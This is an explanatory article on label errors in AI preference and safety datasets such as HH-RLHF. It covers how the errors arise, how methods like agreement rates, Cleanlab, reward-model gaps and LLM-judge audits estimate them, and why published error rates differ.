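# Label errors in preference and safety datasets and their downstream effects

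## What is a label in these datasets, and what makes one wrong?

Language models learn how to behave partly from labelled examples. A label is a judgment about a piece of text, such as that one answer is better than another or that an answer is unsafe. Developers collect these labels in large datasets, then use some to train models and others to test them. A label error is a label that departs from a stated standard. Because people use several standards, the same label can be correct by one and an error by another.

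Developers use most of the labels in post-training, the work that turns a network into an assistant after it has already gained most of its knowledge. That knowledge comes from pretraining, in which the network reads a very large amount of text and learns, in the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models, "exactly one skill: predict the next token" (a token is a word or part of one). A pretrained network does little except continue text. In his RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained many open models, shows Llama 3.1 405B before post-training completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the name, then continues with calendar facts and other stray web text.

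### One preference pair and one safety label

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert builds a pair from a prompt that asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The chosen poem, which begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow", follows the rule. The rejected poem, which begins "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", breaks it. Lambert generated the rejected poem from the same prompt without the rule, so nobody had to judge the quality of the poems to label them.

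Most preference pairs have no rule for deciding which response is better. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert presents two poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better, a question with no answer to look up. Even when a pair does have a correct answer, "chosen" means only that a response was preferred to the other one. Both responses may be wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison.

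A safety label marks a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Suppose someone asks a model how to open a car without the key, and the model suggests calling a breakdown service and having proof of ownership ready. An annotator marks the response safe. The prompt is harder to label because a thief and an owner who has lost the keys would type the same words, so its label depends on the labelling guidelines, the written rules that annotators apply. Many safety labels are in red-team datasets, collections of conversations in which people or models tried to get a model to produce harmful output.

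Writing a usable safety question is difficult. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI researchers first asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful" (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Instead, they asked narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

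### Who produces the labels

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, chose them with a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Crowdworkers still do this kind of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions workers from data platforms who carry out preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Users also produce labels when they choose between two chatbot answers or click a thumbs-up button. An LLM judge, a language model asked to compare responses or check a label, can produce verdicts far more cheaply than any of these people.

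How much each group contributes to the newest models is not public. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, vendors and the company's own models among its data sources, but has no separate entry for preference labels. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. He adds that many teams new to the method avoid collecting human data and use a ready-made reward model (a model that scores responses) instead. Errors in the old dataset used to train that reward model can then affect new models, even if no one on the new team has seen the labels.

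Annotators for an early Anthropic dataset rated each pair of responses on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other, but the developers reduced these ratings to a binary label before training the reward model. The label therefore records which response an annotator preferred, but not how strongly.

### From labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward model fitted to human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues did this in three steps, which became the standard outline:

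1. Annotators wrote example answers, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. Annotators ranked several responses to each prompt, across 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.
3. The language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

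The third step used no human labels, so errors in the annotators' rankings reached the trained model through the reward model's scores. One ranking mistake could also produce several wrong labels, because annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time and the team split every ranking into all its possible pairs. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, and placing the best response last would reverse eight of them.

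Turning comparisons into scores requires a formula that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score does not change the probabilities. With a one-point lead, about 27 labels in 100 should favour the lower-scoring response, so a label that does so is not automatically an error.

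The reward model starts with poor scores and improves them by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labels. For one preference pair the standard loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. Reversing the label without changing the scores raises the loss to about 2.13, nearly seventeen times as much. Because training reduces the total loss, a reversed label has a strong effect on the scores, and the effect is strongest where the reward model was most confidently right.

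The reinforcement learning step maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result about the RLHF objective: the best possible model gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β), where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for that response. Solving for the reward gives

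r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π(y) is the new model's probability. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that contains only the model's own probabilities:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

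Reducing this loss makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks against the label. The reward implied by the model's probabilities is r̂ = β log(π/π₀). A pair gets a weight of 0.12 if r̂ is two points higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, and 0.88 if it is two points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. But a given disagreement gets the same weight whether the model or the label is wrong.

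In 2026, post-training uses preference labels alongside written specifications such as constitutions and rubrics, feedback from LLM judges, and rewards that a program checks automatically, for instance by running code the model has written. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reviews work on rubrics. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an eight-stage recipe from Amazon, uses checkable rewards early and RLHF last, for open-ended quality that no program can verify, with no newly commissioned human annotation. Anthropic uses post-training to align Claude Opus 5 with the values in a written constitution, and still pays people to choose between responses.

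### Three meanings of "wrong"

The simplest kind of error is a slip. An annotator compares two answers to "How many kilometres is five miles?", sees that 8 is right and 3 is wrong, but clicks the button under 3. The label contradicts the annotator's own judgement, and asking the same person again would probably correct it.

A label can also break the guidelines even when it accurately records the annotator's judgment. For example, the guidelines may require annotators to prefer a true statement to a false one, whatever the style. An annotator might still choose a response that gives the wrong year for a battle over one that gives the right year, because the first is better written. Asking the annotator again may well produce the same label. Finding the error takes someone who knows the guidelines and checks the year.

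Some labels are correct for the question annotators were asked but wrong for the purpose the data is later used for. Suppose a prompt asks for help breaking into a neighbour's house. One response lists the tools and the steps, and the other lists only the tools. An annotator who has to pick the less harmful response correctly picks the second. Later, an engineer who needs examples of safe answers takes every chosen response in the dataset, including the list of burglary tools. That response was chosen only because it was safer than the alternative, so rechecking the label against its original instructions would confirm it.

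The meaning of a preference label depends on what annotators were asked to judge. The pairs in HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset, record which response is more helpful or more harmless, according to AIKosh's *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, a catalogue entry on an Indian government site. These labels don't show whether either response is acceptable. BeaverTails, a dataset built on red-team prompts, has separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, as *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) explains, so anyone who uses it has to pick the right column. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A pair of responses to a dangerous request could therefore have opposite labels in training and evaluation, each correct under its own instructions.

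An error rate means little without a stated standard for what counts as a correct label. Some preference pairs may have no single correct label under any standard, because annotators differ in taste and values as well as in how carefully they label.

### Where the errors fall

Given a standard for which label is correct, the flip rate ε is the probability that a binary label is the opposite of the correct one. Two datasets with the same average ε can have very different effects on a model.

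With random flips, each label is independently reversed with the same probability ε, such as 10%. The flips make the data less informative but don't bias it toward any particular kind of answer.

In class-dependent noise, ε depends on the correct label. Annotators who skim long transcripts might label 20% of unsafe responses as safe, but only 2% of safe responses as unsafe. In a dataset of 900 safe and 100 unsafe responses, that makes 38 errors, or 3.8% overall, even though a fifth of the unsafe responses are mislabelled. For preference pairs, the nearest equivalent is an annotator who favours the response on the left, and so errs more often when the better one is on the right.

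Instance-dependent noise means that the probability of an error depends on the content of the item. Lambert lists several habits that produce it, including being swayed by a response's opening words, length, formatting, or flattery. Suppose annotators choose correctly 95% of the time when the better answer is longer, and 60% of the time when it is shorter. Length then helps predict the label even between answers of equal quality, so a reward model can lower its loss by scoring longer answers higher, and more data of the same kind would reinforce this preference.

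### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers often have no correct labels to compare with, and fall back on comparing annotators with each other. Inter-annotator agreement is how often two annotators give the same item the same label. It can flatter a dataset badly when one label is much more common than the other. In this invented example, Ana and Ben each label the same 100 responses:

| | Ben: safe | Ben: unsafe | Total |
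|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: safe** | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| **Ana: unsafe** | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| **Total** | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 86 of the 100 responses, but on only six of the 20 that at least one of them called unsafe.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance if each kept their own proportions of safe and unsafe but handed the labels out blindly. Both would say "safe" with probability 0.86 × 0.88 = 0.757, and both would say "unsafe" with probability 0.14 × 0.12 = 0.017, which makes 0.774 in all. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the annotators actually filled:

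κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The InstructGPT annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, well below Ana and Ben's rate. If the InstructGPT annotators picked each side of a pair about equally often, chance agreement was 50% and their kappa was about 0.45, higher than Ana and Ben's.

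Neither measure shows whether the annotators are right. If two annotators both favour long answers, they will make the same errors, and these will raise their kappa.

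## How can wrong labels be found without an answer key?

Most preference and safety datasets come without correct labels to check against, and collecting more opinions is expensive. Jigsaw paid 1.5 cents for each judgement in its Civil Comments dataset. At that rate, ten judgements on each of two million comments, in seven categories, would cost about two million dollars, according to *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of error, such as disagreement between annotators or a label that a model would not have predicted, but all of these signs can have other causes.

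### What disagreement implies

Suppose every preference pair has one correct label, and two annotators each get it wrong with probability ε, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

Solving for ε gives

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 70% then implies that about 18% of each annotator's labels are wrong. For the InstructGPT annotators, who agreed 72.6% of the time, the formula gives about 16%. (The equation has a second solution, 1 − ε, because two people who are nearly always wrong also agree. The formula takes the lower one.)

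Estimating error rates from how often two annotators agree also requires assuming that they are equally accurate. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. The crowdworkers were wrong about 25% of the time if both groups erred equally often, but about 37% of the time if the researchers never erred. Adding a third annotator would make it possible to calculate each error rate without assuming they are equal. Any two annotators with error rates ε₁ and ε₂ who agree on a fraction A of comparisons satisfy (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂) = 2A − 1, so three annotators give three equations for three unknown rates.

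A more serious problem is that pairs differ in difficulty. Annotators would also agree 70% of the time if 40% of pairs had an obvious answer that everyone gets right and the other 60% were toss-ups on which they agree half the time. The dataset would then contain no errors if the toss-ups have no correct answer, but 30% of its labels would be wrong if they have one that annotators cannot see. The formula gives an error rate of 18% in both cases.

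When annotators share a habit, the formula underestimates the error rate. Suppose that in 20% of pairs the longer answer is worse but both annotators always choose it, while on the remaining pairs each errs independently 5% of the time. They agree on 92% of pairs, so the formula gives an error rate of 4%, but the true rate is 24%.

Many public datasets have only one label per item, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. Zhu and colleagues use similar texts in place of extra annotators. They turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compare its label with those of its two nearest neighbours. If all three texts have the same true label, their recorded labels can be treated as three labels for one item. For a safe/unsafe dataset, the three unknowns are the share of texts that are truly unsafe and the two rates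 at which annotators mislabel unsafe and safe texts. The frequencies of patterns such as "safe, unsafe, unsafe" give enough equations to solve for them. The method then ranks texts by how strongly their neighbours' labels disagree with their own, and flags as many as the estimated rates imply.

In one BeaverTails exchange that the method flagged, a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books, and the model answers that this cannot be done legally. The annotators had labelled the exchange unsafe, and the method changed the label to safe, which looks right. But an exchange with the same question followed by working instructions would share most of its words and probably be close to it. The correct label for that exchange would be unsafe, and the method would count the two correct labels as a disagreement.

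Annotators can also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human ratings, for similar items rated by the same person, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. These inconsistencies were common and point to unstable labels, though a small change in wording sometimes justifies a different score. The test doesn't detect an annotator's fixed bias, because that bias affects similar items in the same way.

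### Confident learning

Confident learning, the method behind the software package Cleanlab, compares each label with a model's prediction (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019, *Confident Learning*). The method first splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them and predicts the labels of the fourth. Repeating this for each part gives every item an out-of-sample prediction, meaning one from a model that never saw the item's label. A model that had seen the label might have memorised it.

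Here is an invented dataset of eight responses:

| Response | Given label | Predicted probability of safe | Predicted probability of unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | safe | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | safe | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| D | safe | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| E | unsafe | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| F | unsafe | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| G | unsafe | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| H | unsafe | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The second step sets the threshold for each class to the average probability that the model gives that class among responses carrying its label. The threshold is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10)/4 = 0.70 for "safe" and 0.75 for "unsafe". A response counts as truly safe if its probability of being safe is at least 0.70, and as truly unsafe if its probability of being unsafe is at least 0.75. If a response meets both thresholds, it is counted in the class with the higher probability.

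Counting the responses gives a matrix of given against estimated labels:

| | Estimated safe | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Given safe** | 3 | 1 |
| **Given unsafe** | 0 | 3 |

The only suspected error is D, which is labeled "safe" but has a 90% predicted probability of being unsafe. H reaches neither threshold, so it stays out of the matrix, although a cruder rule would have flagged it along with every other label whose probability is below 50%. The last step scales each row to the number of items with that label, which turns the 3 in the bottom row into a 4. The estimated error rate is one in eight, or 12.5%.

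Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the error in the model's predictions stays within a limit and the chance of a labeling error depends only on an item's true class. The second condition is reasonable for photographs of animals, where people mistake leopards for jaguars far more often than for bathtubs. In preference data, however, errors are often instance-dependent, meaning that they also depend on features of the individual item. A model that has learned annotators' preference for long answers will also flag correct labels from annotators who were not swayed by length.

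Unpredictable labels cause even more trouble. A model that has learned nothing useful about eight more responses, four marked "chosen" and four "rejected", might give the chosen ones probabilities of 0.46, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.54 of being chosen, and the rejected ones the same four probabilities. Because all the predictions are weak, both thresholds fall to 0.50. Every response reaches one of them, and half land in the wrong cell of the matrix, so the estimated error rate is 50% even if every label is correct. H was not counted as an error earlier because the model was confident about the other responses, which kept the thresholds high.

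Something like this probably happened to Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab on five datasets and reported that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% of those in SHP, another collection of human preferences, were suspect. In the other three, the figure was 6% or less. They counted 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, so they apparently separated the pairs and treated each response as good or bad by itself. But "chosen" only means better than the other response, which the model was not given. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that classifying a single response as chosen or rejected was 5 to 15 points less accurate than comparing the two. The three datasets with low rates contain ratings of individual responses,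 which a model can predict from one response alone.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) tested the method on ten other datasets of images, text and audio, and showed flagged items to five crowdworkers each. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted the given label. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items, but the share ranged from 15 of 100 for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 275 of 307 for the sound clips of AudioSet. The number of flagged items is therefore a poor estimate of the number of errors. It can also be too low, because the workers checked only flagged items and could not find errors the method had missed.

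### Reward models as detectors

A reward model can check a preference pair more directly, using the gap r(chosen) − r(rejected), which is negative when the model scores the rejected response higher. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each on the same data in a different order, and averaged their gaps for each pair. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average, even though the models had trained on those labels.

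A pair about how to study for a test had an average gap of −5.86, which gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.3% under the Bradley-Terry formula. Another pair, about planning an outdoor running routine, had a gap of 0.003. Both of its responses only asked the user what kind of running or programme they wanted, so it is hard to see how labelling either one as preferred could be an error.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the gap could detect wrong labels by sorting a separate set of pairs by gap, dividing them into groups of 500 and having GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the human labels in the group with the lowest gaps, 54% where the gap was near zero and 96% in the group with the highest gaps. GPT-4 would therefore probably reverse a label with a strongly negative gap. When the gap is only slightly negative, GPT-4 is about as likely to agree with the label as to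 reverse it, so counting every negative gap as an error would include many labels that may be correct. Even a perfect reward model would give some honest labels negative gaps, because the Bradley-Terry formula allows for annotators who prefer the lower-scoring response.

The ten models were also trained on labels from the same annotators. If most of those annotators liked flattery, all ten models would score it highly, and the labels of the few who disliked it would look wrong. Yeh, Tao and colleagues reduced this risk in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024) by taking a vote among eight reward models from other sources, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. In 7% of HH-RLHF pairs, none of the eight agreed with the human label, and in another 19%, between one and three did.

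Three people then reread 160 of the pairs and explained their choices, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. In one pair that all eight models had scored against the label, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests asking the dog, and the rejected one suggests a bed and some toys. Of the pairs where all eight models and most of the rereaders disagreed with the label, 64% were plainly mislabelled like this one. The others included matters of taste and pairs in which both responses were harmful or irrelevant. The 64% figure is rough because it is based on at most 40 pairs.

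The vote worked less well on the harmlessness part of the dataset, where the rereaders often marked both responses as bad. A reward model can only score one response above the other, even when both are harmful. Fewer than half of the models agreed with the label in 39% of harmlessness pairs, compared with 21% of helpfulness pairs.

For HH-RLHF, the agreement formula, the ten-model average and the eight-model vote all suggest an error rate of about a quarter. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model-based figures depend on the cutoff the researchers choose for calling a label wrong. If all eight outside models must oppose a label, the vote's estimate falls to 7%.

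### Asking someone to look again

Another way to find wrong labels is to have a person or an LLM judge reread the item. Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows why the rereader should not see the original label. People in an experiment compared pieces of text, and Wu then secretly swapped their recorded preferences. They did not notice 91% of the swaps. An annotator who confirms an earlier label may therefore be confirming a choice they never made. Fifteen LLM judges caught almost every swap when their earlier reasoning was still available, but missed more than half without it. This suggests that they had been matching text rather than judging the answers again.

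Experts who know the guidelines come closest to an answer key, but people who recheck labels also make mistakes. In the study by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, crowdworkers looked at a photograph labeled "tick" and accepted the computer's suggested alternative, "scorpion", but the animal was a camel spider. The three people who rechecked labels for Yeh and colleagues reached only fair to moderate agreement on Fleiss's kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa for three or more annotators.

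Which items people reread matters as much as who rereads them. A random sample estimates the error rate for the whole dataset. If 20 of 200 sampled items are mislabeled, the estimated rate is 10%, give or take four points. Rereading only flagged items shows how often the flags are right, but not how many errors went unflagged. But a random sample misses nearly all the individual errors in a large dataset, so anyone who wants to correct them needs a filter to choose what to reread.

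### One audit from start to finish

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) built such a filter at Google and followed it with an LLM judge. They audited HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 20,000 responses that people graded from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They assumed that showing a model one labelled pair as an example should move its prediction for a pair with a similar prompt towards the second pair's label.

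For each HH-RLHF pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They then showed the language model Qwen3.5-9B the conversation with both responses and measured the probability it gave to the human choice, first without an example and then with each neighbour and its label as an example. The influence of a neighbour is

influence = log P(label, given the neighbour) − log P(label alone)

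If a neighbour lowers the probability of the label from 60% to 30%, its influence is log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69. Each pair's score comes from averaging the influences of its 15 neighbours and comparing the result with the neighbours' own averages. Scoring the whole training set took less than ten hours on a single A100 processor.

The "Shapley" in the title refers to a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. The full calculation would require testing every combination of the 15 neighbours, more than 32,000 for each pair. Song and colleagues instead tested one neighbour at a time. In a trial on 200 HelpSteer2 responses, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with a more thorough estimate. The correlation between two halves of that estimate was 0.73, so testing one neighbour at a time lost little.

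They flagged the 8,500 training pairs with the most extreme scores, about 5% of the total. Very low scores belonged to labels that the model gave an ordinary probability at first, but a much lower one once it was shown the neighbours. Very high scores also turned out to be suspicious. They mostly belonged to labels whose initial probability was so low that almost any example raised it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed each flagged pair alongside its most contradicting neighbour, the one with the most negative influence. It had to decide whether either label was objectively wrong, and which, and was instructed not to mark close calls as errors. In one case from the test set, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The human annotator had preferred a response that suggested trying to drive as a test over one that advised against driving and offered to call an Uber. In the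 neighbouring pair, a user wants help cheating their way out of a drink-driving charge, and the annotator had preferred the refusal. Gemini judged the first label wrong.

#### What the audit found

Gemini identified the flagged pair as mislabelled in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for randomly selected pairs put through the same procedure. The filter therefore found errors at more than twice the random rate, but it missed most errors in the dataset. If 14.9% of all 160,800 labels are wrong by Gemini's standard, the training set contains about 24,000 errors, and the 8,500 flagged pairs included 2,750 of them, about one in nine. The audit found 3,873 faulty records in total, including neighbours that Gemini also identified as mislabelled.

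On HelpSteer2, the team began with responses that had the top grade but made the model worse at predicting other top-graded responses. They matched these with similar responses graded 0 or 1, which gave 70 pairs. Gemini confirmed that the grades contradicted each other in 18 of them, compared with four of 70 control pairs. In one of the 18, two users had asked for studies on road-reporting systems, and both responses gave sources or statistics that nobody could verify, but one had a grade of 4 and the other a 1.

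The team also flagged 450 pairs in the HH-RLHF test set, and Gemini confirmed 191 errors among those pairs and their neighbours. The error rate was 31.5% for the flagged pairs alone, compared with 18.4% for random pairs.

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same test pairs. Gemini found a contradiction in 38% of pairs, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. All three gave the same verdict on only 48% of pairs, while three judges answering at random in those proportions would agree on about 33%. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in strictness, but their figures don't support this. If Claude were simply stricter, it would confirm only contradictions that Gemini also confirmed, and the two would agree on 87% of pairs. No two judges agreed on more than 68%. At least two of the three confirmed 118 of the errors, and all three confirmed 38.

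#### Do the errors behave like errors?

Song and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on the full training set and measured its reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward implied by the model's probabilities is higher for the chosen response. Near the end of training, reward accuracy was 71% for a sample of clean pairs and 41% for the confirmed errors. On most of the confirmed errors, then, the model favored the response that annotators had rejected, even though it was trained on their labels. Accuracy was about 65% for pairs that the filter had flagged but Gemini had cleared.

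This is good evidence that the confirmed labels conflict with the rest of the data, but weaker evidence that they are wrong, because a correct label would produce the same result if most annotators had made the opposite mistake. In the same experiment, the loss on each pair partway through DPO training separated confirmed errors from other pairs somewhat better than the neighbour score did, and took a similar amount of computation. However, using this loss to detect errors requires training on the bad labels first.

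Correcting the data helped a little. A model trained on the original labels scored 68.45% on the test set, and the best model trained on corrected labels scored 68.96%. A second run on the same corrected data, with an earlier version of the training software, reached only 68.55%. The team also continued training from a shared checkpoint, five times with the corrected data and five times without, and the average gain on a corrected version of the test set was 0.15 points. Gains were larger on the 142 test pairs whose labels the team had reversed based on Gemini's output. The largest was 3.5 points, or five pairs. In the repeated runs, every model trained with corrected data scored higher on those pairs than every model trained without it.

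#### How far to trust it

The audit used one model to find the neighbours, another to score their influence and a third to judge which labels were wrong, with no human relabelling. As a further check, Song and colleagues had three more models choose between the responses in the confirmed test errors. These models disagreed with the human choice 73% to 83% of the time, about twice their rate for the whole test set. They also disagreed with it in 53% to 61% of the flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared, so the filter had already selected pairs on which models and people differ. Song and colleagues acknowledge that if language models share a preference that people lack, this procedure would record it as human error.

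Gemini's instructions also put harmlessness before helpfulness, while many of the original annotators had simply chosen the more helpful response, so some of their labels may be correct answers to the question they were asked. Gemini was also shown every original choice and told to look for contradictions. When the team gave it 99 of the training pairs a second time, it repeated its verdict on 90, which shows that it was fairly consistent but not that it was right. Having people reread a few hundred randomly chosen pairs without seeing the original labels would have given a much better idea of how many of the 3,873 suspected errors are real.

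## How many labels are wrong in preference datasets?

Published error rates for preference datasets run from 1% to 48%, and much of that range comes from different definitions of an error. HH-RLHF has the most estimates because it is so widely used. By late 2024 it had more than 1,000 citations, and developers had trained more than 200 models on it, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset.

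### Agreement rates from the developers

The earliest figures are agreement rates. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% for the InstructGPT contractors who labelled the training data, and 77.3% for a second group who labelled none of it. The first group had passed a screening test that the second had not taken. The agreement formula gives an error rate of 16% for the first group and 13% for the second. The test was meant to select people who could spot harmful output and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and such people don't necessarily agree with each other more often. The second group may also have seen easier pairs. Neither agreement rate is low for this kind of work. Researchers who compared summaries in an earlier project agreed with each other 73% of the time.

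*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF, reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers 63% of the time and calls this agreement "poor". The researchers had picked workers mainly for their writing, on the theory that people who held interesting conversations would also judge responses well, and did not filter them by agreement. Workers mostly used their own idea of what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They were told to reward only responses that were honest as well as helpful, but they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Anyone who chose such a response over an honest one broke the guidelines, even if they sincerely preferred it.

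The 63% figure is an average over a changing workforce, and the researchers thought quality had probably improved during the project. They also left out every pair on which a worker expressed only the weakest available preference, so the published dataset lacks some of the most closely matched pairs.

Agreement depends on the question as well as on the annotators. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers compared responses separately for helpfulness and safety, and agreed 69% and 67% of the time. When the researchers asked for one overall preference instead, agreement fell to 62%. By the formula, the estimated error rate rises from about 20% to 26%, though nothing suggests that annotators were less careful. To give a single verdict, they have to decide how much helpfulness to trade for safety, and people decide that differently.

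### One method, five datasets

Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions, on five datasets:

| Dataset | Labelled by | Samples | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
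| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The last two figures are not plain error rates, because Pan and colleagues apparently had each response judged without the one it was paired with, and Cleanlab flags about half of all labels when a model has so little information. The figure for SHP, a collection of paired Reddit responses, is close to half. Pan and colleagues describe in their appendix how they prepared the first three datasets, but not these two.

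A trained model's accuracy is also direct evidence against the 39% figure for HH-RLHF. If annotators reverse a share ε of labels at random, even a perfect model can match only 1 − ε of the labels in a test set, or 61% if ε is 39%. Yeh and colleagues trained an ordinary DPO model on HH-RLHF that matched 72% of the test labels, so random flips cannot affect more than about 28% of them. This limit doesn't apply to mistakes that annotators make consistently, such as always choosing the longer answer, because a model can learn to make them too.

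The low rates need equally careful interpretation. Pan and colleagues split the grades in each dataset at the median and counted only responses above it as good. HelpSteer grades helpfulness from 0 to 4. If its median is 3, a response that deserved a 3 but received a 0 falls in the lower class either way, so the error isn't counted. For PKU-SafeRLHF, they split responses by severity of harm, so the 1.44% measures errors in safety grades, not in judgments about which of two responses is better. None of the five figures is the flip rate of a set of preference pairs.

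### Why the estimates for HH-RLHF differ

| Source of the estimate | Method | What counts as wrong | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers | 63% agreement with crowdworkers | Departing from one correct label per pair | 25% if both groups err equally, 37% if the researchers never err |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models trained on the same labels | A higher average score for the rejected response | 25% |
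| Yeh and colleagues | Vote of eight reward models | At least five models oppose the label | 26% |
| Yeh and colleagues | The same vote | All eight oppose it | 7% |
| Song and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro reviews random training pairs | "Objectively wrong", with close calls excused | 15% |
| Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab | A single response looks unlike its label | 39% |

Excluding the last row, the estimates are mostly lower where the standard for calling a label wrong is stricter. The estimates near a quarter count every disagreement about which response is better, even when the two responses were nearly equal. The estimates of 7% and 15% count only labels that a language model or a whole committee of reward models judged clearly wrong.

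Most of the standards used to check these labels come from AI. Yeh and colleagues describe top reward models as typically trained on datasets such as UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. When such a model disagrees with a human label, the disagreement may reflect only a difference between human and GPT-4 preferences. However, at least one of the eight voting models was trained on a mixture that included HH-RLHF itself, which biases the vote towards agreeing with that dataset's labels.

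Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, looked for label noise without using a judge. They flipped a growing share of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models on the results. As more labels were flipped, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. This happened sooner with HH-RLHF than with UltraFeedback or PKU-SafeRLHF, which they took as a hint that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to begin with. But they also found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be much more alike than those in an UltraFeedback pair. Near-identical responses would push predictions towards 50% even if every annotator had been careful. Some of the contested quarter are therefore probably close calls.

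### Six sources of unreliable labels

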